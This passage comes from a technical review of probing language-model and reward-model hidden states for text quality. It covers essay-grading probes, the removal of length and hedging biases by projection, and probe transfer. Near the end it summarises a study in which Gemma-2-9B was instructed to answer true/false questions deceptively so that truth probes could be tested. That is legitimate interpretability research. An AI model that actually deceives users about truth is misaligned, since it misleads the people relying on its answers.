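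However, the model needed to work through the expressions step by step. On the most deeply nested ones, it got 99% of the final answers right when it did so, but only 59% when it had to answer immediately, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear probe can read a combination only if the model has computed it. An ordinary reward model scores a text without writing anything first, so its hidden states may lack judgements that take many dependent steps. If they do, a nonlinear probe would have to compute those judgements itself.

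### Strong and weak hypotheses

The reply shows that a model can represent a complicated property along a direction. The linear representation hypothesis concerns whether models generally do so. Lee and colleagues adopt Smith's 2024 distinction between the strong hypothesis, that a network represents all the features it uses as directions, and the weak hypothesis, that it represents some of them this way.

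The strong hypothesis is probably false. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around circles. Lee and colleagues list several other shapes, including a spiral along which GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit additions. They also list a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, that represents a token's position by something like the layers of an onion.

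If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, no direction puts them in order from Monday to Sunday, so a linear probe can't read off the number of the day, but it can still identify a particular day. A probe whose weights point from the centre towards Wednesday gives Wednesday a score of 1, Tuesday and Thursday 0.62, and the other days less, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Wednesday from the rest. If the days lay in order along a straight line, no threshold could do this, because Wednesday would always score between Tuesday and Thursday.

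A curved representation can therefore make a property easier for a linear probe to read. Suppose a text is best when it is moderately formal. If informal, moderate and formal texts lie at −1, 0 and 1 along a line, no weight gives the moderate text the highest score. If the line bends so that they lie at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), a linear probe can score the moderate text highest by using the second coordinate. So a linear probe can still work on a counterexample to the strong hypothesis.

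The weak hypothesis has plenty of support. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, political perspective and sycophancy, among other things. None of the studies they list found one for the quality of a text, and finding a direction for one feature is little evidence that another feature has one. No counterexample could refute the weak hypothesis, because it holds only that some features have directions.

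Lee and colleagues therefore propose asking about one case at a time. The researcher fixes the model, the place in the model, the feature, the set of texts and the error they will tolerate, then checks whether any linear probe stays within that error. For text quality, a researcher might ask whether a weighted sum of the values in Skywork's last hidden state can predict a particular group of editors' choices between short stories with at least 80% accuracy. The answer may differ for another layer or another group of editors.

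### Linear representation without linear access

Even when a model does represent its features as directions, a linear probe may not be able to read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the text:

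h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where z_i is the strength of feature i and a_i is its direction. Linear access means that each feature also has a vector of probe weights b_i for which b_i·h is close to z_i.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers but represents three features, and each text has at most one of them. A formal text has the state (1, 0), a funny one (0, 1) and an ironic one (0.5, 0.5). Each feature has a direction, so all three are linearly represented. But a linear probe's score for the ironic text is always the average of its scores for the other two, so no threshold can separate irony from both. A nonlinear probe can identify irony by checking whether both numbers are 0.5.

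Real hidden states have thousands of numbers and many features present at once, and each of those features can disturb the probes for the others. The probe for feature i computes

b_i·h = z_i(b_i·a_i) + sum over the other features j of z_j(b_i·a_j)

The last part of the argument concerns interference. If k features are present and the total interference must stay below some small error, each can contribute only about 1/k of that error. Making the overlaps k times smaller takes about k² times as many dimensions.

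Garg and colleagues turn this reasoning into bounds on the number of dimensions a layer needs to store m features when at most k are present at once. With nonlinear readers, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, a result already known from signal processing. With linear probes, about k² log m are enough, and at least about (k²/log k) × log(m/k) are necessary. These formulas omit constant factors, so they show how the requirement grows but can't be used to calculate the total for a particular model. Doubling k roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed with a nonlinear reader and nearly quadruples the number needed with linear probes.

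If at most k features are present in any one text, the number of features a layer with d dimensions can store grows exponentially with roughly d/k when they can be read nonlinearly, and with roughly d/k² when they must be read linearly. In both cases, the layer can store far more features than it has dimensions when k is small. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant and a nonlinear output function to the linear probe, as logistic regression does, barely changes the number of features.

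A long story probably has many features present at its last token, which is when linear access is hardest to achieve. But the bounds apply when probes must recover every feature accurately in every combination. A researcher who wants to predict quality needs only one probe to work, and can accept some errors. Training a reward model also favors keeping whatever predicts the raters' choices linearly accessible, because the head can use only what is linearly accessible.

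The weights that read a property best may differ from the direction in which the model writes it. Linear access requires b_i to have little overlap with the directions of other features, but b_i doesn't have to point the same way as a_i. Garg and colleagues construct representations in which the two are almost at right angles, although they show that this can't happen if both vectors have lengths close to 1.

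### Whether a successful probe proves linear encoding

A probe's success is weaker evidence for a linear encoding than it seems. A random nonlinear layer, if it is wide enough, makes almost any smooth function of its inputs readable by a weighted sum. The untrained networks in Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation are an example. If c and r go through a few dozen units with random weights, a linear probe on the output can almost certainly separate the good answers from the bad ones, even though the network has learned nothing about answers.

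This further weakens the argument from nonlinearity, because a combination can be linearly readable from a hidden state even if the model wasn't trained to make it so. It also weakens the evidence from successful probes. If a probe can separate the four kinds of answer, the model may have learned to compare tone with accuracy, or its layers may only have mixed the two enough for a fitted probe to recover the comparison.

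Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to tell these possibilities apart. The first, which they used in their simulation, predicts the hidden states from the property and measures how much of the states' variation the property accounts for. This share fell from 99% to 78% when they trained the network without penalising large weights, even though linear decoding was still perfect. The second checks whether the directions in which the states vary most are the ones that follow the property. The third checks whether a probe fitted under one set of conditions still works under another. Six pretrained vision models did better on these tests than random networks would, but fell well short of what a mostly linear encoding would produce.

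Applying this standard to text quality requires care because a language model also represents topic, grammar, tone and much else, so even a perfectly linear quality feature would account for only a small share of the variation. Kutluozen and colleagues allow for this by comparing that share with the largest share any single direction could have. They also point out that a model can represent a property faithfully along a curve and still score low on all of these tests.

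### The case for polynomial probes

If a linear probe fails, the researcher has to decide which nonlinear probe to try next. Lee and Kondor argue in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) that the choice should be limited to polynomials, which are sums of products of the numbers in the hidden state. A linear probe is a polynomial of degree 1, and adding products of two of these numbers makes it degree 2, or quadratic.

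Lee and Kondor's argument starts from two language models that give the same outputs for every input, each computing its outputs by multiplying its last hidden state by a matrix. They prove that, under certain conditions, each model's last hidden state must be an affine function of the other's, meaning that it can be obtained from the other's by multiplying by an invertible matrix and adding a constant vector. For example, one model's state could be (x₁, x₂) and the other's (y₁, y₂) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂), with the output matrix adjusted to compensate. The models' behaviour gives no reason to treat either set of numbers as more correct, so a kind of probe that can read a property from the first model should also be able to read it from the second.

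Linear probes meet this requirement. The probe 2x₁ + x₂ on the first model gives the same score as 2y₁ − y₂ on the second. The product x₁x₂ becomes y₁y₂ − y₂², which is still quadratic but has two terms. A researcher who allowed only products of two different numbers would therefore find the property in the first model but miss it in the second. Allowing every term up to degree 2 would let the researcher find it in both.

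Lee and Kondor add a requirement of simplicity. The probes must form a family with a finite number of adjustable weights, and the sum of any two probes must also belong to the family. They prove that the only families that satisfy both requirements, apart from the trivial one containing only zero, are those made up of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. The linear probe is therefore the simplest useful member of a series, and the quadratic probe is the natural next step.

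The proof about equivalent models applies only to the last hidden state, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that other layers may have different symmetries. It also requires the output matrix to have as many linearly independent rows as the hidden state has dimensions. A language model's vocabulary is usually large enough for that, so the proof can apply to an LLM judge. A reward model's output matrix has only one row, the reward head w. Two reward models can therefore give identical scores while their last hidden states differ arbitrarily in directions orthogonal to w, so identical scores don't establish an affine relation between the hidden states.

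The argument's conclusion also depends heavily on how it defines simplicity. Small neural networks with a fixed number of units can adapt to any affine change too, by adjusting their first matrix, but they don't count as simple because adding two of them gives a network with twice as many units. The argument is a good reason to include quadratic probes in a comparison, but a weak reason to exclude small networks.

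Quadratic probes also need a lot of data. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 weights including the constant and a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million. A cheaper version multiplies two weighted sums and adds a third:

score = (u·h + a)(v·h + b) + w·h + d

This needs about 12,300 weights. It also meets the requirement about coordinates, because a weighted sum remains a weighted sum after an affine change. If c and r are among the numbers in the state, it can compute c × r directly.

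Lee and Kondor tested these probes on tasks where the answer depends on a combination of properties. In one, they embedded two properties in 64 numbers and tested whether a probe could tell if the properties were equal, as in the example of confidence and correctness. The linear probe was 50.1% accurate and the full quadratic probe 100%. In another, the probes had to tell whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using the hidden states of small Pythia language models. Lee and Kondor first fitted simple linear probes to each word and then combined the scores. A weighted sum of these scores had an AUC between 0.73 and 0.76, while a product of weighted sums reached 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic probe reached only 0.82 to 0.87 because it overfitted.

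The subject and the verb in this test came from different sentences, so the model had never processed them together and couldn't have computed whether they agreed. The reply to the nonlinearity argument predicts this result for a combination that the earlier layers haven't made.

The most relevant experiment for evaluation concerns refusals. Refusing a dangerous request is good and refusing a harmless one is bad, so the label depends on risk and refusal together. A linear combination of one risk score and one refusal score detected bad responses with an AUC of 0.906, and a product of weighted sums of the same scores reached 0.976. The linear result is surprisingly high, because it would have been about 0.5 if all four combinations of risk and refusal had been equally common and the scores had captured nothing else. The linear combination also used only those two scores. The full hidden state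 at the end of the response might already represent how risk and refusal combine, in which case a linear probe could detect it there.

### Essay quality

The practical importance of the nonlinearity argument depends on how much better nonlinear probes predict evaluative labels than linear probes do from the same hidden states. The most direct evidence comes from student essays, which teachers have graded in large numbers.

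Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, used essays from eight assignments, with grades for overall quality and for traits such as content, organisation and sentence fluency. They gave a language model the assignment, the essay and an instruction to evaluate one trait, then fitted a separate probe to the output of each attention head at the last token. They trained each probe on seven assignments and tested it on the eighth. The nonlinear probe was a small network with 256 units. The table gives the average agreement with the human grades, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it penalises large errors more than small ones.

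| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.654 | 0.554 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.631 | 0.500 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.652 | 0.587 |

The linear probes did better for all three models. For overall quality the two kinds of probe were almost equal, with the linear probe scoring 0.709 and the other 0.689 for Qwen3-8B. The largest gaps were in traits such as organisation, where they scored 0.590 and 0.296. All of these figures are too high because Chi and colleagues picked the attention head with the best test results, but they did this for both kinds of probe.

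Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent essay traits linearly. But the nonlinear probe, a network with 256 units, can compute any weighted sum of the 128 numbers from an attention head, so it could have matched the linear probe. Its lower scores must come from how it was fitted or how badly it carried over to a new assignment. It had about 33,000 weights, compared with 128 for the linear probe, so it had more opportunity to learn peculiarities of the seven training assignments. The experiment shows that a standard nonlinear probe found nothing useful that the linear probe had missed, though a better-fitted one might have.

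Their other experiments fit the idea that the model combines essay and context before the probe reads the result. With the same essays, average agreement for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.652 to 0.576 without the assignment, to 0.541 without the instruction, and to 0.527 without either. The hidden state at the last token evidently represented the essay more usefully for grading when the prompt included the assignment and the instruction.

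A single direction still didn't capture everything. For each trait and assignment, Chi and colleagues computed a direction of increasing quality from the differences between the average states of essays with different grades. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Across assignments, the directions for language and narrative quality were fairly similar, with values above 0.7, but those for other traits varied widely. This may be a remnant of the problem with brevity, where the best weights depend on the prompt. Or good essays on different subjects may just differ from bad ones in incidental ways, which the averages also pick up.

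In *From Texts to Scores*, Zuo, You and colleagues (2026) examined eight language models on two sets of English essays and one of Portuguese essays. Nonlinear probes gave only "marginal and inconsistent" improvements over linear ones, and they conclude that most of the information about essay quality is linearly decodable. The linear probes also transferred partially to new assignments, even when the grading criteria differed. This is stronger evidence than Chi and colleagues provide because it covers more models and a second language, and because nonlinear probes that roughly match linear ones are a fairer comparison than nonlinear probes that do much worse.

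Essay grades may be an easy case, however. Graders follow a rubric that typically awards points for each trait, so the grades are close to a weighted sum by design. They also often correlate with simple properties such as length. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) studies a similar label, the proficiency level of people writing in a foreign language. It compares probes that place all levels along one direction, a probe that can treat each level as a separate cluster, and a baseline that uses only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The probes failed to generalise to essays from other collections. A linear probe that works on one collection may therefore have found a direction that tracks quality only there.

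Nonlinear probes have shown a clearer advantage in predicting preferences between chatbot replies. In Kirin's study, a small network that scored each reply separately beat the linear probe by 3.4 percentage points, too large a difference to be chance on 8,000 pairs. People who compare replies to many kinds of requests have no common rubric, so combinations of properties may matter more to them than to essay graders. But the network could also have learned some of those combinations from the labels, without the model having computed them.

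A nonlinear probe's small average gain over a linear one doesn't rule out important combinations of features. If a combination decides 10% of the pairs and the linear probe is at chance on those, even a perfect nonlinear probe would gain only 5 percentage points. A researcher could test for a particular combination with pairs in which nothing else predicts the better answer. For example, both answers in a pair could make the same claim, one confidently and one with hedges, with the claim right in half of the pairs. The confident answer would be better when the claim is right, and the hedged one when it is wrong. Correctness is the same for both answers, so it cancels in a pairwise linear probe, and confidence alone predicts the better answer only half the time.

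If a linear probe did well on new pairs of this kind, the hidden states would already contain the combination of confidence and correctness. If it stayed at 50% accuracy and a quadratic probe did well, the hidden states would contain confidence and correctness separately, and the quadratic probe would be combining them. If both probes stayed at 50%, the most likely explanation would be that the model couldn't distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones.

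## Shortcuts and changes of data that mislead an accurate probe

A probe can be accurate on new pairs without measuring quality if some simpler feature usually accompanies the better text. Suppose raters preferred the longer answer in 80% of the training pairs, and a probe uses only length. It will be right on about 80% of new pairs from the same source. The same probe will score 50% on a test set where the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, and 20% on one where it is better in 20% of them.

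Real probes are more likely to combine a shortcut with something useful. Suppose length decides a probe's choice in half of the pairs, and in the other half the probe relies on a real sign of quality that is right 75% of the time. If m is the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better, then

accuracy = 0.5 × m + 0.5 × 75%

| Longer answer is better in | Length only | Mixed probe | Quality only |
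|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of pairs | 80% | 77.5% | 75% |
| 50% of pairs | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 20% of pairs | 20% | 47.5% | 75% |

On data like the training data, the probe that reads only quality has the lowest accuracy. A researcher who picks the most accurate probe on held-out pairs from the same source will therefore pick the wrong one. Held-out pairs expose memorisation, but they have the same link between length and preference as the training pairs. The 80% is realistic, since length alone gave the same figure on LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

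### Projecting a direction out

One remedy is to find the direction that represents the shortcut and remove it from the hidden state. *One Bias After Another* tries this on five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the research institute AllenAI, and the oldest, which is built on DeBERTa, an earlier kind of language model.

For each bias, the researchers wrote answers that differ in one feature, such as short and long versions of the same maths solution. They recorded the last token's final hidden state for every answer, averaged the states of the long answers and of the short ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the direction p. The corrected hidden state is

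h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h is how far the state extends along p. With α = 1, the subtraction completely removes the state's component along p, which is called null-space projection. To remove several directions at once, the researchers first made them perpendicular to each other.

If the reward head is linear, the corrected score is

w·h′ + b = (w − α(w·p)p)·h + b

so the projection has the same effect as giving the head new weights. Suppose the third number in the winter poems' hidden states tracks length, which makes p = (0, 0, 1). The head's weights then change from (0.5, 0, 0.35) to (0.5, 0, 0), and both poems score 0.75. The first poem's lead of 0.7 came entirely from length, so it disappears.

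### What the projection repaired

To measure length bias, the researchers used grade-school maths problems, whose solutions can be made longer and stay correct. Each problem had a wrong solution and a correct one, both under 200 words on average, and a padded version of the correct one with about 480 words. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

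| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. It scores 83.7% on padded solutions because it favors longer answers, and the longer answer there happens to be correct. The projection removes this shortcut, which brings the score back to about chance, but it doesn't give the model the ability to recognize correct solutions.

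The four newer models have the opposite bias and give padded solutions lower scores. Their developers curated the training data to stop them from preferring long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. The projection closed most of the gap for three of them, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically clear. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than a point for all four.

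The second bias is against hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. After projection, the penalty for each model was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

Before that correction, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always preferred the plain version of a correct answer to the hedged one on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After projection, it preferred the plain version in 65% of the questions it ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those it got wrong. So the reward model represented a link between hedging and its own assessment of the answer, much like the combination of confidence and correctness in the earlier example, but a general bias against hedging had masked it.

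Position bias was harder to remove. When the researchers moved the correct option between positions A and D in multiple-choice maths questions, DeBERTa's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, which the projection reduced to 4.3. The standard deviation fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, and didn't fall at all for Skywork-Llama-8B.

The right strength α also differs between models. In another experiment, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured how strongly the rating a model rewarded most correlated with the answer's correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, this correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α = 1 and dropped to about zero with α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 with α = 1. The direction evidently contained useful information about confidence as well as the bias, and finding a good α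 requires labelled answers.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers removed length, position and uncertainty together. They call this non-inferior, but they used a margin of 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less.

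### Biases that resisted

Agreement with the user was one of the biases the method couldn't repair. The researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model had answered correctly without one. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases.

Projecting out the direction for agreement often reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it also reduced helpful agreement. On the BigBench reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed with wrong suggestions in 36.5% of cases before the projection and 16.0% after it. On questions the model had got wrong by itself, a correct suggestion helped in 57.0% of cases before the projection and 16.8% after it. For AllenAI's model on maths questions, the projection increased agreement with wrong suggestions and made correct suggestions help less often.

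This happens because the correction to the score, −α(p·h)(w·p), depends only on how strongly the hidden state represents agreement. It therefore lowers the score of an answer that agrees with the user by the same amount whether the user is right or mistaken. A better correction would need a direction that distinguishes these two cases, and the researchers found only weak signs of one.

They looked for it with a test they also ran on the other biases. They fitted a linear probe to tell two groups of answers apart, removed the probe's direction, and fitted a new probe to what was left. For agreement, the two groups were answers that agree with a user who is wrong and answers that agree with a user who is right. If one direction contains the whole distinction, the second probe should have an AUC near 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC among the five reward models.

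| Bias | First probe | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with the user | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Writing style of a particular model | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

*One Bias After Another* classes the first three biases as simple and the last two as complex. The numbers support this for agreement, but less clearly for style, whose ranges look similar to position's. Length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, at 0.77 after the removal, looks more like a complex bias than style does. It seems safer to report, for each model, how much of a bias one direction contains than to sort biases into two kinds.

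The evidence that style is a bias at all is also indirect. The researchers measured how much probability a language model assigns to a text relative to nine other language models, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to texts that were relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The reward models may score that model's phrasing higher. Or Qwen2.5-7B may assign more probability to well-written answers than the other models do, in which case some of the correlation reflects quality rather than a style bias. The study didn't hold quality constant, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

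### Shortcuts nobody has named

A more basic limit is that projection can remove a shortcut only after someone has thought of it, written examples of it and measured it. Nobody had reported position bias in reward models before this study, so no earlier correction could have removed it. There is no reason to think the list of known shortcuts is now complete.

Even a familiar shortcut may need measuring again on new data. For open-ended questions, the researchers built a new length direction from answers to such questions instead of reusing the one from maths. The choice of examples also affects what else the projection removes, because p contains everything that differs on average between the two groups. Suppose clarity is the first number in the hidden state and the long poems in the examples also tend to be clearer, so that p is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The head's weights then change from (0.5, 0,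 0.35) to about (0.15, 0, −0.11). The model loses most of its weight on clarity and now penalises length slightly. The projection has replaced one bias with another, as the developers of the newer reward models seem to have done when they curated their data.

The method is still useful. It removed DeBERTa's severe preference for long answers with little downside. But developers only know that a corrected probe is free of the shortcuts they listed.

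### Language proficiency in unseen collections

Testing a probe on data from a different source can reveal shortcuts that nobody has listed. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* reports such a test for the language-proficiency probes mentioned earlier. The data are 6,049 learner texts from nine collections in seven languages, with each text labelled with a level from A1 (beginner) upwards. The researchers fitted five kinds of probe, two of them nonlinear, to the hidden states of seven embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison.

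The probes' average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.587 when training and test texts came from the same nine collections, but 0.379 when the researchers trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth. The study's length-based baseline fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Nonlinear probes didn't solve the problem. The best one on familiar collections, a small network trained on the largest Qwen model's hidden states, fell from 0.740 to 0.473.

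According to the researchers, the probes had learned to recognise the collections by their language, topic, type of task and method of rating. This is plausible because the collections differ in level. In the Italian collection, 96% of the texts are at level A2 or B1. In a collection of English essays by French speakers, 76% are at B2 or above and only one text is below B1. A probe that can tell Italian from English can therefore predict the level fairly well without measuring how well the person writes, but this doesn't help with a collection it wasn't trained on.

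This remains a hypothesis, because the experiment didn't measure how much the probes relied on each of these features. Some of the drop probably has another cause, since the baseline also lost a quarter of its agreement. The collections assign levels differently: one averages three raters' judgements, another uses the course the learner attended, and a third derives levels from pairwise rankings. The same essay might be B1 in one collection and B2 in another, in which case even a perfect measure of proficiency wouldn't match all the labels.

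The essay probes described earlier held up better when Chi and colleagues tested them on a new assignment. But the assignments all came from similar groups of American students, so much less changed between training and testing. "Unseen data" can mean a new question for the same kind of student or a new language, and a probe that works on the new question may still fail on the new language.

### When the preferences change as well

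Reward models have similar trouble with new preference datasets. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one. They trained a small reward model on one dataset, used it to label more pairs from that dataset, and trained a large reward model on those labels. They then tested both models on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. Both are fine-tuned reward models rather than probes on a frozen model, but the same question about shortcuts applies.

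With the standard method, the large models were on average 1.0 percentage point below a ceiling set by training on the original labels when tested on the dataset they had learned from. On other datasets, they were 6.4 points below it. The small model's imperfect labels accounted for only 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The other 5.2 would have remained if the large models had learned from their own dataset's original labels, so better labels of the same kind would not have helped much.

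Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning moves the hidden states towards features specific to the training dataset. They added a penalty for moving the hidden states of the answer's tokens away from those of the original language model. For one Llama model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, the penalty increased its lead over its small teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 1.5 to 8.2 points. The penalised models were best or tied for best in 41 of the 60 comparisons.

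A probe on a frozen model can't have this problem, because training the probe doesn't change the model's hidden states. The proficiency probes show that freezing the model isn't enough, because the probe's own weights can still pick out features specific to the training data.

The penalty also didn't always work. A Qwen model trained with it on HelpSteer3 was slightly better than its teacher on that dataset and 4.7 points better on UltraFeedback, but 2.6 points worse on Anthropic's data. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer didn't fix this. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to raters, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. If the raters for two datasets wanted different things, a model that learned the first group's preferences perfectly would still do badly on the second. The drop in accuracy would then come from a change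 in the label, not a shortcut.

### Probes that carried over

Some probes transfer well. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the shortcuts themselves. They took answers to 4,500 questions and made versions with the same content but a different surface cue. One version added a statement that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and another put "GPT-2:" in front of the answer. They used seven types of cue, each in a favourable and an unfavourable form, and had LLM judges grade all the answers from 1 to 10.

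Unfavourable cues had a much larger effect than favourable ones. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, mentioning the unhappy reviewers lowered the grade by 1.56 points on average. Stating that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered the grade on all nine benchmarks, so a researcher who assumed that praise inflates grades would have corrected this bias in the wrong direction.

In the judge's deeper layers, each type of cue shifted the hidden state along three to five main directions. Adding a cue's main direction to the hidden state of a clean answer lowered its grade, and subtracting it from that of an answer with the cue brought the grade back up. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. Using another cue type's direction had less than half the effect of using the matching one, but at least 2.8 times the effect of a random direction, so the biases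 partly overlap.

Xu and colleagues then used these directions to predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. A linear predictor had an AUC of 0.85 on the benchmarks used in training and 0.82 on three new ones. A more flexible predictor with more features did better on the training benchmarks, at 0.93, but worse on the new ones, at 0.75, so the linear predictor's limited choice of features was an advantage there. A language model given only the text reached 0.63.

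The test used new questions but the same seven types of cue, so the result doesn't show that the predictor would detect a new type. The predictor also only predicts when a judge will be unfair, not whether the answer is good.

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) predict another kind of unreliability, namely whether a judge will change its choice when the two answers swap places. Their linear probe reads the judge's hidden state just before its verdict on the answers in their first order. On 534 pairs from JudgeBench, the probe's AUCs for four judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Without refitting, it reached 0.69 to 0.85 on 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench.

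They also checked whether the probe was only picking up which answer the judge chose. If a judge tends to favour the first answer, choosing that answer is a sign that it may flip. So they compared flipping and non-flipping pairs in which the judge had made the same choice. For Qwen3-8B, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.79, so the choice explained some of the probe's success but far from all of it. In this comparison, the probe had a larger lead, 0.11 to 0.13 for all four judges, over a baseline that used the judge's stated confidence, its output probabilities, its choice and the lengths of the answers.

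Both of these probes predict a judge's own behaviour, and the judge is the same in training and testing, whereas probes for quality or proficiency have to predict the labels of new people with new standards. This difference probably partly explains why the first two transfer better, so it would be a mistake to expect a quality probe to transfer equally well.

### Telling a shortcut from quality

Counterfactual pairs are the most direct test. The researcher changes only the suspected feature of a text and checks whether the probe's score changes. For example, a probe for poem quality could score the same poem with and without a note that its author has won prizes. If the score is higher with the note, the probe responds to reputation. The padded maths solutions and the cues in Xu and colleagues' study work this way.

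Changing only one thing at a time is difficult. Adding a note about the author leaves the poem unchanged, but doubling the poem's length also changes other things about it. Padding usually makes a poem worse, so a lower score for the padded version might be correct. Xu and colleagues reworded answers to change their tone or length, then had people rate them to confirm that quality had stayed the same. Any test that rewrites the text needs this kind of check.

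Testing on held-out topics is better for finding shortcuts nobody has thought of. The researcher fits the probe to poems about winter and the sea and tests it on poems about war, or holds out a whole magazine, period or group of raters. The probe will do worse if it relies on a shortcut that works only for the topics it was fitted to. But if raters prefer longer poems on every topic, the probe can read length and still do well. A failure is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the new raters had the same standards. Having one group of raters judge a sample from both sets of poems would help to settle that.

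Tests with reversed correlations catch the shortcuts that hold across topics. The researcher collects pairs in which the shorter text is better and compares accuracy on these with accuracy on ordinary pairs. In the example at the beginning, the mixed probe scored 77.5% when the longer answer was better in 80% of pairs and 47.5% when it was better in 20%. Dividing the difference in accuracy by the difference in those shares gives

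(77.5 − 47.5) / (80 − 20) = 0.5

which is the share of pairs in which length decided the probe's choice. This works only if the rest of the probe is equally accurate on both sets, so the pairs should be of similar difficulty. LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the shorter answer is usually right, could serve as the reversed set for a probe fitted to other data. A probe fitted to LLMBar itself would need the opposite, pairs in which the longer answer is usually right.

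## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

The model may not use what a probe reads, even if the probe ranks new poems as careful readers do, including on new topics and when the better poem is the shorter one. The model's layers handle every kind of text, so a hidden state contains a lot of information that doesn't affect the current output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. Researchers test whether they do by editing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

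### Removing a direction

One such edit removes the probe's direction from the hidden states by projection, the method used to remove length from reward models. If the verdict changes, the later layers depended on something along that direction.

If removing the probe's direction changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. The same information may lie along another direction, or in the hidden states of earlier tokens, where attention can still retrieve it. The removal may also damage something unrelated. In BAGEL, a model for images and text, a probe could read spatial information, but removing one or more directions had no specifically spatial effect. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), the information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

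In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe reads with what a model responds to. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer "True" or "False" deceptively and split its hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the weights of a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to their removal. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

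Removing features that were high on both lists changed the answer for 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%, although the probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's score. The first group's lead is partly due to how it was selected, because its features had to be ones that affected the answer. The lead was also smaller on statements that hadn't contributed to the rankings, at 12.2% compared with 8.5%. Still, the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features affected the model's answers.

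### Probes that point in the wrong direction

An edit along a probe's direction can also fail because of how the researcher fitted the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse this for ridge regression. If the hidden states are described by directions along which they vary independently, the probe's weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

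where λ is the penalty and n the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the label, while another has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, which may be pure chance. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are 0.24 and 0.01.

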